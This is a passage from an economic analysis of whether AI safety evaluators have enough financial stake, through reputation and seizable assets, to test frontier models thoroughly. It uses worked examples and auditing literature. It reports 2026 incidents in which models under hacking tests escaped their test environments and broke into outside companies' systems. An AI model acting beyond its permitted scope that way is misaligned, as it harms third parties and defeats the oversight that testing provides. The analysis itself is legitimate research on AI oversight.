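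| Surplus ends after five years | $5 million | $19 million |
| Surplus grows by 5 percent a year | $5 million | $100 million |
| Surplus falls to $100,000 per engagement | $2 million | $20 million |

Klein and Leffler observe that a firm that expects its business to grow needs a smaller surplus today to keep it honest. An evaluator in a young, growing industry could therefore have a bond that is large compared with its current profits, though the same growth prospects attract competitors.

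### Whether competition shrinks the bond

A price above cost gives other firms a reason to enter the market. In Klein and Leffler's model, new firms cannot win customers by charging less, because buyers know roughly what high quality costs and take a low price as a sign that the seller will cheat. Firms instead compete by spending on things that would lose their value if customers left, such as advertising or an expensive sign. They keep spending until entry is no longer attractive.

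The bond survives this kind of competition. A firm that spent $50 million building its name and earns $5 million a year from it makes only an ordinary 10 percent return, but it would still lose the $50 million by cheating. The surplus that matters is therefore how much more the firm earns than it could after losing its reputation, even if it paid full price for that reputation.

In McLennan and Park's model, auditors differ only in whether they have a reputation for honesty. A client whose finances turn out to be bad may offer a bribe for a favourable report. Reputable auditors refuse because they charge higher fees, which they would lose if they were exposed. If more auditors acquire a good reputation, they have to attract clients with weaker prospects, who will pay less for an honest report, so the extra fee eventually falls. Once reputable auditors exceed a certain share of the industry,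 the extra fee no longer outweighs the bribe and they cannot be relied on to refuse it. Reputation therefore keeps them honest only while something prevents other auditors from joining the group.

The two models reach different results because their assumptions about buyers differ. In Klein and Leffler's model, buyers refuse a price that is too low to keep the seller honest. An AI developer buying an evaluation may accept such a price, since most of the people a bad evaluation would harm are not paying for it. A government that relied on the evaluation could insist on a better-paid evaluator, but it would need to know what thorough testing costs. McLennan and Park's model therefore seems closer to AI evaluation, at least where developers choose their own evaluators.

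For now, few organizations can run the hardest tests, which limits entry and may protect the surplus. Training more evaluators would let the industry do more testing but could reduce what each evaluator stands to lose. If new rivals took half of the example evaluator's engagements and cut its surplus on the rest to $100,000 each, its bond would fall from $50 million to $10 million.

This surplus is hard to measure even in financial auditing. Most studies in McLennan and Park's survey find that the largest firms charge more than smaller ones, but some find no difference. A higher fee may also reflect higher costs.

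### Adding what a court could take

Through a lawsuit, victims can recover assets, such as cash, that keep their value when a firm's reputation is damaged and its customers leave. Dye (1993), in *Auditing Standards, Legal Liability, and Auditor Wealth*, included this in a model of what clients pay for an audit. The fee depends on both the information the audit provides and the value of the right to claim against the auditor's wealth if the audit turns out to have been substandard. Dye treats this right as an option because it pays out only in some circumstances, and it is worth more when the auditor is richer.

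The same wealth gives the auditor a reason to be careful. McLennan and Park point out that if auditors differed only in wealth, the wealthy ones would drive out the others unless the poorer firms had lower costs. In practice, both reputation and legal exposure probably matter. One study they describe, by Firth, found that British auditors criticized by a government department lost clients and charged new clients less, but their fees from existing clients did not fall. The criticism itself took no money from them, so the lost business suggests that reputation mattered. However, a study by Lennox found no fall in demand after criticism. Neither result suggests that an auditor always forfeits its entire bond when its work is questioned.

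The losses from reputation and from lawsuits come out of the same total value, *W*. Take the example evaluator, with its $50 million bond, $20 million in seizable assets and $30 million of insurance. Suppose a catastrophe drives away all its clients and a court then awards $80 million in damages. Victims can collect only $20 million from the evaluator and $30 million from its insurer, because the future profits that might have helped to pay the rest are gone. With the $50 million in lost business, the total is $100 million, not the $130 million you would get by counting the full award.

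If the clients stayed, the evaluator could pay the last $30 million of the award by borrowing against its future profits or selling part of the business. The total loss would then be $80 million. With an award of $200 million, the evaluator would lose everything whether the clients stayed or left.

A company's market value already reflects its expected profits and the assets it owns, so adding its cash or franchise value would count them twice. The specialized test software could also be counted twice. Its $2 million resale value counts as a seizable asset, and the other $8 million is already in the bond, because the evaluator's surplus includes whatever the software earns beyond its value to anyone else.

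Insurance compensates victims, but the insurer bears the loss. Coverage therefore adds to the evaluator's own incentive only if the insurer can adjust the premium to the evaluator's care. If the insurer can't, this evaluator has only $70 million of its own to lose, so $100 million is a generous estimate of its incentive to be thorough.

### How owners can lower the limit

An evaluator's owners can also choose how much of their wealth to expose to the firm's debts. In a traditional partnership, creditors may be able to collect from each partner's personal wealth. Incorporation generally limits the owners' losses to what they have put into the company. If five partners each had $10 million outside the firm, incorporating could put $50 million beyond a court's reach without changing the firm's staff or clients.

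*Incorporation and the Audit Market* (Dye, 1995) models what happens when auditors gain the option to incorporate. The wealthiest auditors, whose personal wealth had provided the most security, incorporate, take wealth out of their corporations and earn higher profits than before. The least wealthy either leave the market or earn less, presumably because they had little to protect and now face competition from richer firms with limited liability.

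In Dye's earlier model, an audit firm's owners have some reason to leave money in the firm. If clients pay partly for a claim on the auditor's wealth, an auditor with less wealth should earn a lower fee. This restraint would be weaker for AI evaluators, because many of the people whom a catastrophe would harm have no dealings with the evaluator or the developer, so they cannot demand a lower price when the evaluator becomes less able to compensate them.

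Che and Spier (2008), in *Strategic Judgment Proofing*, studied owners who put strangers at risk in this way. A firm can borrow through senior debt, which gives the lender first claim on its assets if it goes bankrupt, so accident victims are paid only after the lender. Suppose the example evaluator borrows $15 million against its $20 million of assets and pays the money out to its owners. The payout lowers the evaluator's total value from $100 million to $85 million and puts the $15 million out of victims' reach. After a catastrophe, the lender takes $15 million of the assets, leaving only $5 million for the victims.

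Che and Spier find that, for a given amount of borrowing, senior debt gives the owner a stronger incentive to take precautions than either junior debt, which the firm repays later, or the sale of shares to outsiders. A senior lender can expect repayment even after an accident and so charges less interest, which leaves the owner with more profit to lose. If the firm sold shares instead, outside shareholders would bear part of the loss that the owner's carelessness causes. But protection from victims' claims makes senior debt attractive, and owners borrow more of it than is good for society.

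Future profits are harder to shelter than cash because the firm has not earned them yet. If the example evaluator took out the loan and let its insurance lapse, its total value would be $55 million, including $50 million in reputation.

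## Why the size of the harm drops out of the evaluator's decision

Suppose a developer hires the evaluator with the $50 million bond to test a new system. Assume the evaluator has no other assets and no insurance, so its total value, *W*, is also $50 million. It can evaluate the system thoroughly or save money by being lax. Combining Shavell's limit on what a party can lose with Klein and Leffler's bond gives a condition for when thorough work pays.

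Some writers on AI have come close to this combination. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) applies the idea of a judgment-proof firm to insurers that might one day check AI developers. He argues, without a formula, that for extreme catastrophes insurers would have "no more at stake than a paid auditor" because they could not cover the cost. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) models the testing of AI systems mathematically but leaves the incentives for low-quality auditing as an open question.

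### When thorough work pays

Let *c* be the extra cost to the evaluator of being thorough, and let *d* be the amount by which thoroughness lowers the probability of a catastrophe. A lax evaluation leads to a catastrophe that a thorough one would have prevented with probability *d*. If that happens, there is a chance *a* that someone traces the catastrophe to the evaluator's poor work. The evaluator then loses an amount equal to the harm, *H*, or everything it has, whichever is smaller. A risk-neutral evaluator therefore gains from being thorough when

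*c* < *a* · *d* · min(*H*, *W*),

where min(*H*, *W*) is the smaller of the two amounts. Society bears the whole harm whether or not anyone blames the evaluator, so thoroughness is worthwhile for society when

*c* < *d* · *H*.

Once the harm *H* exceeds the evaluator's total value *W*, the evaluator's condition becomes *c* < *a* · *d* · *W*, which does not depend on *H*.

The formula is a simplification, because clients do not withdraw business in proportion to the harm. They might abandon an evaluator over a small failure or forgive a large one. But the evaluator cannot lose more than *W*, so *a* · *d* · *W* is the most it can gain by preventing these catastrophes.

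The gain from thoroughness could be larger if people also blamed a lax evaluator for catastrophes that a thorough evaluation would have missed, as a court might under the broader negligence rule. A thorough evaluator would then avoid blame for all catastrophes, including those it fails to prevent. If the chance of a catastrophe after a lax evaluation were twice *d*, the gain would double, but it still would not depend on *H*.

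The cost *c* includes both testing and the expected loss of future business. In the earlier example, the evaluator spends $750,000 on each engagement and expects $2.5 million in future surplus from each client. Suppose that skipping most of the tests would save $600,000, and that a thorough evaluation is 16 percentage points more likely to drive the client away. The expected loss of business is then $400,000, which, added to the $600,000 for testing, makes *c* $1 million.

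Strict evaluators may lose business. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues that companies often prefer auditors who produce favourable evaluations and may "opinion-shop" for a lenient one. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) adds that an auditor who voluntarily adopts strict independence rules takes a business risk, because little prevents competitors from making their audits easier to pass. Weil expects this pressure to outweigh the fear of a damaged reputation. None of these sources measures how often a strict AI evaluator loses a client, so the 16 points are only an illustration.

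Lost business costs society less than it costs the evaluator, because another evaluator can do the work. Using the same *c* in both conditions therefore understates how often thoroughness is worthwhile for society.

### The example in numbers

Suppose a thorough evaluation costs the evaluator an extra $1 million and lowers the probability of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. If the catastrophe happens, there is a 50 percent chance that someone traces it to the evaluator's poor work. The table shows what thoroughness is worth for harms of different sizes, before subtracting the $1 million.

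| Harm | Gain to the evaluator | Gain to society |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| $50 million | $25,000 | $50,000 |
| $1 billion | $25,000 | $1 million |
| $10 billion | $25,000 | $10 million |
| $10 trillion | $25,000 | $10 billion |

For a harm of $10 billion, society gains $10 million from a more thorough evaluation that costs an extra $1 million. The evaluator gains only $25,000, so being thorough leaves it $975,000 worse off. If the harm rises to $10 trillion, society's gain rises to $10 billion, but the evaluator's stays at $25,000.

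The gap has two causes. Imperfect attribution halves the evaluator's gain at every level of harm. The limit on the evaluator's losses further divides the gain by 200 when the harm is $10 billion, because that is 200 times the evaluator's total value, and by 200,000 when the harm is $10 trillion.

For harms below $1 billion, the lax evaluation is also better for society, because the extra testing costs more than the expected harm it prevents.

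### How large a bond would be enough

Rearranging the evaluator's condition gives the smallest bond that makes thoroughness pay:

*W* = *c*/(*a* · *d*).

In the example, this is $2 billion, which is 40 times the evaluator's bond and more than the $1.5 billion valuation that Irregular was seeking. It is also only a fifth of the $10 billion harm, so a bond smaller than the harm can sometimes give an evaluator enough reason to be careful.

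In this example, each extra dollar spent on the thorough evaluation prevents $10 of expected harm, so a bond smaller than the harm can make the evaluation worth its cost to the evaluator. This is consistent with Shavell's result that, under strict liability, a risk-neutral party takes efficient care only if its assets cover the harm. Shavell's party can adjust its care a dollar at a time, and the last dollar of efficient care prevents only a dollar of expected harm, so the party won't spend that dollar if it stands to lose less than the full harm.

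Less productive tests require a larger bond. Suppose another $1 million of tests would lower the probability of the $10 billion catastrophe by only 0.02 percentage points. The tests would still be worth $2 million to society, but the evaluator would need a $10 billion bond to gain from running them.

The required bond is very sensitive to the other numbers. This table changes the original example as described in each row.

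| Assumptions | Required bond | Is $50 million enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | $2 billion | No |
| Chance of attribution is 10 percent | $10 billion | No |
| Four developers supply all the work equally | $5.2 billion | No |
| Thoroughness lowers the probability by 1 percentage point | $200 million | No |
| Thoroughness costs $100,000 | $200 million | No |
| Thoroughness costs $100,000 and lowers the probability by 1 point | $20 million | Yes |

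With only four developers, each client accounts for $12.5 million of the bond, so the same 16-percentage-point rise in the chance of losing one costs $2 million instead of $400,000.

In the original example, this kind of solution doesn't work for harms between $1 billion and $2 billion. Thoroughness is worthwhile for society, but an evaluator that pays only half the time, and never more than the harm, would expect thoroughness to save it less than $1 million, however rich it was. The cause here is imperfect attribution, which a larger penalty could correct if the evaluator could afford to pay it.

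### Why this does not make every evaluator lax

If a lax evaluation is profitable when the harm equals the evaluator's total value, it is also profitable for any larger harm. The same reasoning applies to thorough evaluations. In the last row of the table, thoroughness costs $100,000 and is worth $250,000 to the evaluator, so it will evaluate thoroughly whether the harm is $50 million or $10 trillion, as long as the other numbers stay the same.

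Society should want more testing as the potential harm grows. For a harm of $10 billion, spending $1 million on testing is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of the harm by at least 0.01 percentage points. For a harm of $10 trillion, a reduction of 0.00001 points is enough. But if an evaluator has $50 million to lose and a 50 percent chance of having the harm attributed to it, it would need a reduction of at least 4 points in both cases to justify spending the same $1 million. An evaluator may therefore test enough for moderate disasters but stop far too early when a system could cause an extreme one.

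Weil's comparison between insurers and paid auditors therefore seems too strong. Suppose an insurer has promised to pay up to $2 billion if the developer is liable for a catastrophe. Lowering the probability of the catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points would reduce the insurer's expected payout by $2 million, assuming a court is certain to hold the developer liable. That is twice the cost of the thorough evaluation, so the insurer would want it done even if the total harm were $10 trillion. A harm of $10 trillion would give the insurer no more financial reason to pay for further tests than a harm of $2 billion, but it would still have much more at stake than the evaluator.

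A larger disaster would probably lead to a more thorough investigation, which could raise the chance of attribution, but even certain attribution would only double the evaluator's gain to $50,000. For the most extreme disasters, attribution might fail altogether. An essay in Noema points out that nobody could sue over human extinction, or after a catastrophe that left no working legal system. The evaluator would lose its business in such a disaster anyway, but that loss is still at most $50 million.

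People's concern for others can make the size of the harm matter again. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, criticizes the standard judgment-proof model for counting only a party's current financial assets. The model leaves out future profits, which franchise value includes, and anything people value besides money. In the example, suppose the evaluator's managers treat each dollar of harm to other people as a loss of 10 cents to themselves. With a possible harm of $10 billion, the thorough evaluation would then be worth an extra $1 million to them, enough for them to choose it. For a harm of $10 trillion, a hundredth of a cent per dollar would be enough. The formula therefore describes only the financial incentive, and an evaluator whose staff want to prevent catastrophes may do much better than it predicts.

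An evaluator can also refuse the work. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors, who usually have far less capital than developers or insurers, may rationally decline to assess the riskiest systems. They might fear, for example, a lawsuit from a developer whose share price fell after an honest report. In the example, the evaluator earns $250,000 above normal returns from an engagement, so it would refuse the work if it saw more than a 0.5 percent chance of losing its $50 million as a result. The decision depends on the chance of that loss, not on how far the harm exceeds $50 million. Refusing would avoid giving false reassurance, unless the developer then hired a less careful evaluator.

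### False reports and insufficient effort

An evaluator can fail by not looking hard enough for a danger, or by finding one and hiding it. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) makes a related distinction between auditors who can't run the necessary tests and auditors who don't disclose the risks they find. A bond large enough to prevent false reports may still be far too small to make the evaluator look hard enough.

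An evaluator that hides a danger saves nothing on testing, because it has already done the work. It only keeps business that it might lose by reporting honestly. Hiding the danger also leaves evidence, such as test results and messages, and staff who know about the finding could expose it before any catastrophe.

Suppose the evaluator has found a serious danger and is certain to lose the client by reporting it. With 20 equal clients, an honest report costs the evaluator $2.5 million. If an exposed lie would cost it its whole $50 million bond, honesty pays when the chance of exposure is above 5 percent. Suppose also that an honest report would lower the probability of a catastrophe by 10 percentage points, and that investigators would have an 80 percent chance of uncovering the lie after such a catastrophe. Lying then carries an 8 percent chance of exposure even without a leak, so the evaluator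 reports the danger.

The result changes if the evaluator has only four equal clients. An honest report would then cost it $12.5 million, and it would lie unless the chance of exposure was above 25 percent. Most of that chance would have to come from leaks.

In a case about the failed bank Continental Illinois, Judge Easterbrook distinguished honesty from careful work in auditing when he described an accountant's greatest asset as its "reputation for honesty, followed closely by its reputation for careful work." Rothenberg (2016), in *Auditor Reputation Losses, Legal Liability Damages, and Standards*, quotes his argument that joining in the fraud would have been irrational because two years of fees could not approach what the auditor would lose if people thought it had covered up fraud. But that comparison leaves out the chance of exposure. Risking $50 million to protect $2.5 million is profitable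 if the auditor is confident enough that nobody will find out.

Lack of effort is harder to punish, because a careful evaluator can miss a danger too. In Rothenberg's model, auditors differ in ability, but nobody, including the auditor, knows how able a particular auditor is. Ability and effort both raise the chance of detecting a false statement in a client's accounts. When an auditor approves accounts that later prove false, clients think less of its ability and take some of their business elsewhere. Fear of losing business makes the auditor work harder even if it faces no risk of a lawsuit.

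One mistake might not cost an evaluator its whole bond. Suppose clients think an evaluator is equally likely to be strong, catching 80 percent of dangers, or weak, catching 60 percent. A weak evaluator misses dangers twice as often as a strong one, so after a miss clients should lower the chance that it is strong from one half to one third. If the bond is proportional to that chance, the evaluator loses a third of its $50 million, or about $17 million. The gain from thoroughness in the original example then falls from $25,000 to about $8,300.

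Rothenberg also finds that adding the threat of a lawsuit can reduce an auditor's effort. If the legal standard is low, an auditor may choose to do more than the law requires to protect its reputation. Once lawsuits are possible, and if damages are not too high, its best choice can be to fall below the standard, save on testing and accept the risk of damages. Adding assets that a court can seize to the reputational bond therefore increases what the evaluator can lose but does not guarantee better work.

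### More than one dangerous client

An evaluator can lose its business only once. Suppose it takes on another client whose system could also cause a $10 billion catastrophe. The possible harm doubles to $20 billion, but the evaluator's bond grows by only $2.5 million.

This need not weaken its incentive to test each system carefully. If the catastrophes are rare and have unrelated causes, the evaluator is very unlikely to face both. With a $50 million bond, being lax with one client costs it $25,000 on average, and being lax with both costs about $12 less than $50,000. The same bond can therefore deter laxity in each of many unrelated evaluations almost as strongly as in a single one, although it may be too small for any of them.

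The incentive weakens relative to the harm when the same mistake affects several clients. Evaluators often reuse their tools, and according to Irregular, one fault in its test environment affected three developers. Suppose one faulty test could make the evaluator miss the same danger in two systems, so that either both catastrophes happen or neither does. Lowering the probability that both happen by 0.1 percentage points would be worth $20 million to society but still only $25,000 to the evaluator.

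Earlier mistakes can also reduce what the evaluator has left to protect. Suppose it suspects it missed a serious danger for a previous client and sees a 40 percent chance that this will put it out of business anyway. Being thorough with the next client then protects the bond only in the other 60 percent of cases, so the gain falls from $25,000 to $15,000. Poor work can therefore make further poor work more attractive, especially if the evaluator expects the earlier failure to come to light soon.

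### When the developer's losses also have a limit

The developer has its own reason to want an accurate evaluation, because it may have to pay for any harm its system causes. If the developer could pay for the $10 billion catastrophe in full and was certain to be held liable, a thorough evaluation would save it $10 million on average, so it would pay the extra $1 million. A developer worth only $500 million would save $500,000 on average, so it would refuse.

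In Lawfare, Friedman applies the same limit to developers. In Oxford Law Blogs (2025), he names it as one of three main causes of underinvestment in safety, along with competition between developers and slow regulation. Weil likewise writes that judgments above a developer's liquidation value "deter nothing", although the part of a judgment that the developer can pay still gives it a reason to be careful.

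Trout used to give limited assets more weight. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), he described an "extreme judgment-proof problem" in which few if any parties could be held accountable after the worst catastrophes. In his 2025 article, he considers whether developers could pay $20 billion, roughly the most he thinks commercial insurers could cover for one company. He concludes that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon almost certainly could, but many startups plausibly could not. He based this on finances from mid-2025, when he put Anthropic's valuation at about $60 billion, so his doubts about startups now apply less clearly to Anthropic and OpenAI.

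Friedman and Trout largely consider harms of different sizes. A developer that could pay $20 billion might still be unable to pay for a pandemic. Even if it couldn't cover the full harm, a rich developer would have a strong reason to buy the evaluation in the example. If the harm were $10 trillion and the developer could pay $1 trillion, thorough testing would save it $1 billion on average, which is only a tenth of the gain to society but 1,000 times the extra cost of the evaluation.

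Trout thinks the race for market share matters at least as much as limited assets. He doubts that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would act very differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash in case of an accident. Competition can make testing much more expensive for the developer than for the evaluator. Suppose a thorough evaluation delays a release and costs the developer $100 million in lost profits, on top of the extra $1 million. The developer would want the evaluation only if it had more than $101 billion to lose. If the possible harm were $10 trillion, the evaluation would be worth $10 billion to society, but a developer worth $50 billion would still refuse it.

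The evaluator's costs also depend on what the developer wants. If the developer mainly wants a favourable report, the evaluator risks losing the client by testing strictly. If the developer wants to know whether its system is dangerous, the evaluator may lose the client by being lax. In the example, if a lax evaluation were 24 percentage points more likely to lose the client than a thorough one, the added expected loss of $600,000 would cancel out the evaluator's savings on testing. Even a very small bond would then make thorough testing more profitable. But the developer would have to check the work closely enough to notice skipped tests, and the less it stands to lose from a catastrophe, the less reason it has to check.

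## When a small bond may still be enough

In the running example, thorough work costs the evaluator an extra $1 million, while avoiding blame for a catastrophe is worth only $25,000 to it. That comparison leaves out other reasons to be thorough. An ordinary mistake might ruin a careless evaluator long before any catastrophe, and clients might leave over poor methods even if nothing went wrong. The staff may also want to prevent a disaster, partly because they could be among its victims. Whether these reasons make up for a small bond depends mostly on what clients can see and how they react.

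### Ordinary mistakes that drive clients away

An evaluator that skips checks might publish wrong results, leak a client's secrets or damage somebody else's computers. Suppose that skipping checks on one engagement saves $1 million but adds a 5 percent chance of a mistake so embarrassing that every client leaves. The evaluator would expect to lose $2.5 million of its $50 million bond, so it would do better to be thorough even if there were no chance of a catastrophe.

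Let *q* be the added chance of such a mistake and *f* the share of the franchise value, *V*, that the mistake destroys. As long as both kinds of failure are unlikely, the evaluator gains from being thorough when

*c* < *a* · *d* · min(*H*, *W*) + *q* · *f* · *V*.

The table applies this to the original example, in which the bond is the evaluator's only asset and the harm is larger than the bond. The last column shows the smallest bond that would make it worthwhile for the evaluator to be thorough.

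| Added chance of a mistake | Share of the bond lost | Gain from thoroughness with a $50 million bond | Bond needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | $25,000 | $2 billion |
| 1% | All | $525,000 | $95 million |
| 2% | All | $1.03 million | $49 million |
| 5% | All | $2.53 million | $20 million |
| 5% | One fifth | $525,000 | $95 million |
| 10% | One fifth | $1.03 million | $49 million |

The evaluator breaks even when lax work raises the chance of a mistake by about 2 percentage points, or by about 10 points if a mistake destroys only a fifth of the bond. In the first case, if thorough evaluators make such mistakes in 3 percent of engagements, lax ones would have to make them in about 5 percent.

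Ordinary mistakes also come to light sooner than catastrophes. If an evaluator were lax on all 20 of its engagements in a year, and each carried a 5 percent chance of a ruinous mistake, it would have a 64 percent chance of making at least one that year, so it could not count on years of profit before anyone found out.

However, the fear of visible mistakes encourages only the care that prevents them. Suppose half of the extra $1 million pays for checks that prevent visible mistakes and half pays for a search for rare dangers, and only the search makes a catastrophe less likely. The evaluator will pay $500,000 for the checks, which avoid an expected loss of $2.5 million and keep its record free of visible mistakes. It will skip the search, which also costs $500,000 but is worth only $25,000 to it. If the possible harm is $10 billion, the search is worth $10 million to society.

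The search would pay for itself if skipping it added about 1 percentage point to the chance of a visible mistake. That is possible, since the same people do both jobs and may bring the same habits to each. But a client that treats a clean record as proof of a good search is relying on a connection that nobody has measured for AI evaluators.

### What the 2026 incidents cost Irregular

The incidents in Irregular's tests show how clients reacted to one public failure. Anthropic disclosed its case on 30 July 2026, and OpenAI and Meta followed the next week. In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular then said all four developers' cases came from one issue, and that it had told the affected developers in late July.

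The parties described the cause differently. Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" (CBS News, *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*). Anthropic called it a "misunderstanding between our evaluation partner and us" (quoted in Griffin and Metz, *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*). OpenAI (2026) also cited a misconfigured test environment, but thanked Irregular for its partnership. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular attributed the problem to "human oversight" in a single test scenario and reported that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. Globes reported that Irregular accepted some responsibility but also pointed to a particular setup in its customers' software.

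None of the four developers has announced dropping Irregular. OpenAI said in August that the partnership would continue, and Globes reported that Anthropic was still working with Irregular. Omer Nevo, Irregular's technology chief, told Calcalist, "We continue to work with all the companies to understand what happened." Investors also stayed interested. Globes reported that Thrive Capital and Greenoaks Capital were leading the unfinished funding round, which would more than triple Irregular's valuation.

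Some of the favourable evidence is weaker than it looks. Nevo told Globes that Google and OpenAI had "become our clients", but this does not show that Irregular won new customers after the incidents became public, because its tests already included models from both companies. OpenAI later chose four organizations to assess its safety work from inside, and Irregular was not among them. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists them as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. This is not a sign that Irregular lost work, because none of their assignments is the kind of hacking test it runs.

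Irregular did bear some costs. It paused the affected evaluations, investigated them, expanded its manual review of what models do during tests and set up an internal team to challenge its security assumptions. It has not said how much this cost. Lawsuits could still increase the total, but when Martin asked Irregular and three of the developers whether any of the affected organizations was considering legal action, none answered.

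In the example, an evaluator would save money by being lax, even if it were certain to make a mistake, as long as the mistake destroyed less than about 2 percent of the bond. Irregular's losses may have been that small. But demand for AI security testing was growing quickly, and the valuation might have risen further without the incidents. The developers also had few other firms to turn to, and some accepted part of the blame. Nobody has shown that Irregular skipped work to save money, and clients that forgive an honest error might still punish deliberate neglect.

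The incidents also show that small failures can stay hidden. Anthropic found the problem before Irregular did, by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs after a separate incident at OpenAI. Its earliest case dated from April. Two of the three organizations Anthropic's models had broken into told the company they had not noticed, according to CBS News. So the *q* in the formula is the chance that an evaluator makes a mistake and somebody discovers it, which may be much lower than the chance of the mistake alone.

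Clients also influenced what the public learned and when. On 7 August Irregular refused to tell Martin whether the flaw had affected any other clients, although it later said it had already informed the affected developers by then. Irregular said it waited to publish its report until its customers had made their own disclosures, out of respect for their processes. This may have been normal business courtesy, but it gave companies embarrassed by the news partial control over when bad news about their evaluator came out.

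Punishing mistakes can discourage thorough testing. Irregular argues that realistic hacking tests sometimes need controlled access to the internet, because real attackers have it. An evaluator that ran only simple, sealed tests would avoid the risk of internet access but learn less. If a more realistic test added a 1 percent chance of a scandal that wiped out the whole bond, the test's expected cost would rise by $500,000. After the incidents, AI developers and cybersecurity firms began reconsidering how they run such tests, according to Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026).

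Evaluators that expect punishment also have a reason to hide their mistakes. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, expects the threat of lawsuits to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing their own systems' risks. Fear for its reputation could affect an evaluator similarly, and legal penalties for near-misses would face the same problem.

### Clients who judge the method

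Clients could examine how an evaluator works and drop it if its methods fall below an accepted standard, without waiting for a mistake. If lax work on an engagement carried a 2 percent chance that clients would notice and all leave, the evaluator would expect to lose $1 million, as much as it saves. If clients were certain to notice, any bond above $1 million would be enough, compared with the $2 billion needed when only a catastrophe can expose lax work.

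This works somewhat like a negligence rule, because an evaluator that meets the standard escapes the penalty. But most of the improvement comes from checking early. If clients checked the evaluator's methods only after a catastrophe, being thorough would save the evaluator just $50,000, even if clients blamed lax work for as many unpreventable catastrophes as preventable ones.

Clients can punish poor methods only if they can see them. In financial auditing this is hard even after decades of practice. Pritchard (2005), in *The Irrational Auditor and Irrational Liability*, describes an audit as "largely a black box" to outsiders. Published professional standards set a minimum, but investors cannot tell whether the team at a particular company followed its own firm's procedures or how hard it worked. Procedures also have to change as businesses do, and outsiders may not know whether an auditor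 has kept up.

Most readers of an AI evaluation are in a similar position. Irregular says it typically runs at least thousands of simulations before a model's release, usually within 48 to 72 hours. Even an outsider who verified those numbers would not know whether the simulations covered the right dangers. Woodward, an outside expert quoted in The Record, complained that Irregular's report on the incidents gave no dates and no criteria for judging its improvements, and said that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader."

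Developers can see more than the public, but they also depend heavily on what the evaluator tells them. The SC Media commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* points out that a contract can define a test correctly while the evaluator's equipment is set up wrongly, and that the customer often has no control over that equipment. It suggests that buyers ask whether the evaluator could identify which of their tests were affected if it found a fault months later. Records that made this possible would help clients check past work, but they would not reveal dangers that the evaluator never looked for.

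There also has to be agreement on what good work is. Irregular has promised a paper on safe testing practices but had given no publication date when The Record reported on it. OpenAI said it would review how it agrees on the scope of outside tests and what it expects on isolation, monitoring and stopping a test. Rules like these would make accidents less likely, but they would not settle how long an evaluator should look for signs of deception or how many ways of misusing a model it should try. An evaluator could meet a written standard wherever a client can check, and save money by doing less elsewhere.

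People who cannot see how work was done may judge it by the result. Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis for developers' liability, but proposes that courts let a jury decide the case without further evidence of carelessness when a model's behavior closely resembles a deliberate wrong or a crime. Clients could similarly infer that an evaluator was careless if a model it approved later misbehaves. But this would again penalize the evaluator only after the harm, which gives it little incentive in advance when the harm is a rare catastrophe. Official inspectors with a legal right to see the work could avoid this problem, but the system would then no longer rely on reputation alone.

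### Evaluators who want to prevent the harm

The bond model leaves out concern for safety itself, so it may fit AI evaluators poorly. Most of them are non-profits, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Managers who care enough about harm to others will pay for thorough work whatever the size of their bond.

The UK AI Security Institute offers some evidence that an evaluator can be careful without a bond. In July 2026, models from OpenAI and another developer went beyond the permitted scope of one of its hacking tests. OpenAI reports that the institute's security monitoring detected the activity three days after the test began, and that the institute contained it within about an hour and published an account of it. Irregular, which unlike the institute has profits to protect, learned of its problem from a client. But the tests differed,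 and the institute answers to ministers, so the contrast does not prove that its staff's motives made the difference.

Even a well-motivated evaluator needs money for testing. In the example, the extra tests cost $600,000 per engagement, not counting any business the evaluator might lose. Running them on all 20 engagements would cost an additional $12 million a year, nearly as much as METR's whole revenue in 2024. A non-profit that wanted to run every worthwhile test would have to find donors, charge developers or do fewer evaluations. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the problem "as always, is money", and that evaluators need a viable business model.

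Concern about safety can become a reason to be lenient. Suppose an evaluator cares only about preventing harm. A thorough evaluation of a system that could cause a $10 billion catastrophe prevents $10 million of expected harm, but it also makes the developer 16 percentage points more likely to end the relationship. If the evaluator expects to do seven more equally valuable evaluations for that developer, and believes that nobody as careful would replace it, then being thorough now reduces the harm it expects to prevent later by $11.2 million. It could sincerely conclude that it does more good by being lenient and keeping its access. But the same reasoning will apply at the next evaluation, so it may never do the thorough evaluations it kept its access for.

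Developers still largely control that access. The agreements that ITPro describes will give OpenAI's four assessors unusually deep access, including to unreleased models, source code and the researchers who work on them. But OpenAI chose the assessors, and Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish its findings. An evaluator with high standards has little effect if the developer picks someone else or withholds the evidence that would reveal a danger.

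Evaluators also depend on employees' willingness to talk to them. OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn of 2026, and CNBC reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on sensitive company information, disputed Balesni's account and said it remained committed to outside assessment. Whoever is right, an evaluator's good intentions cannot make up for missing information if employees are afraid to share it.

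Evaluators can also become too sympathetic without noticing. Pritchard argues that auditors unavoidably form ties with their client's managers, and that these ties bias their judgment and lead to errors that are very hard to correct. The same could happen to evaluators who work inside a developer for months. They would learn more than an outsider could, but they would also spend their days with people who have good reasons to believe the system is safe.

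### Evaluators who would be among the victims

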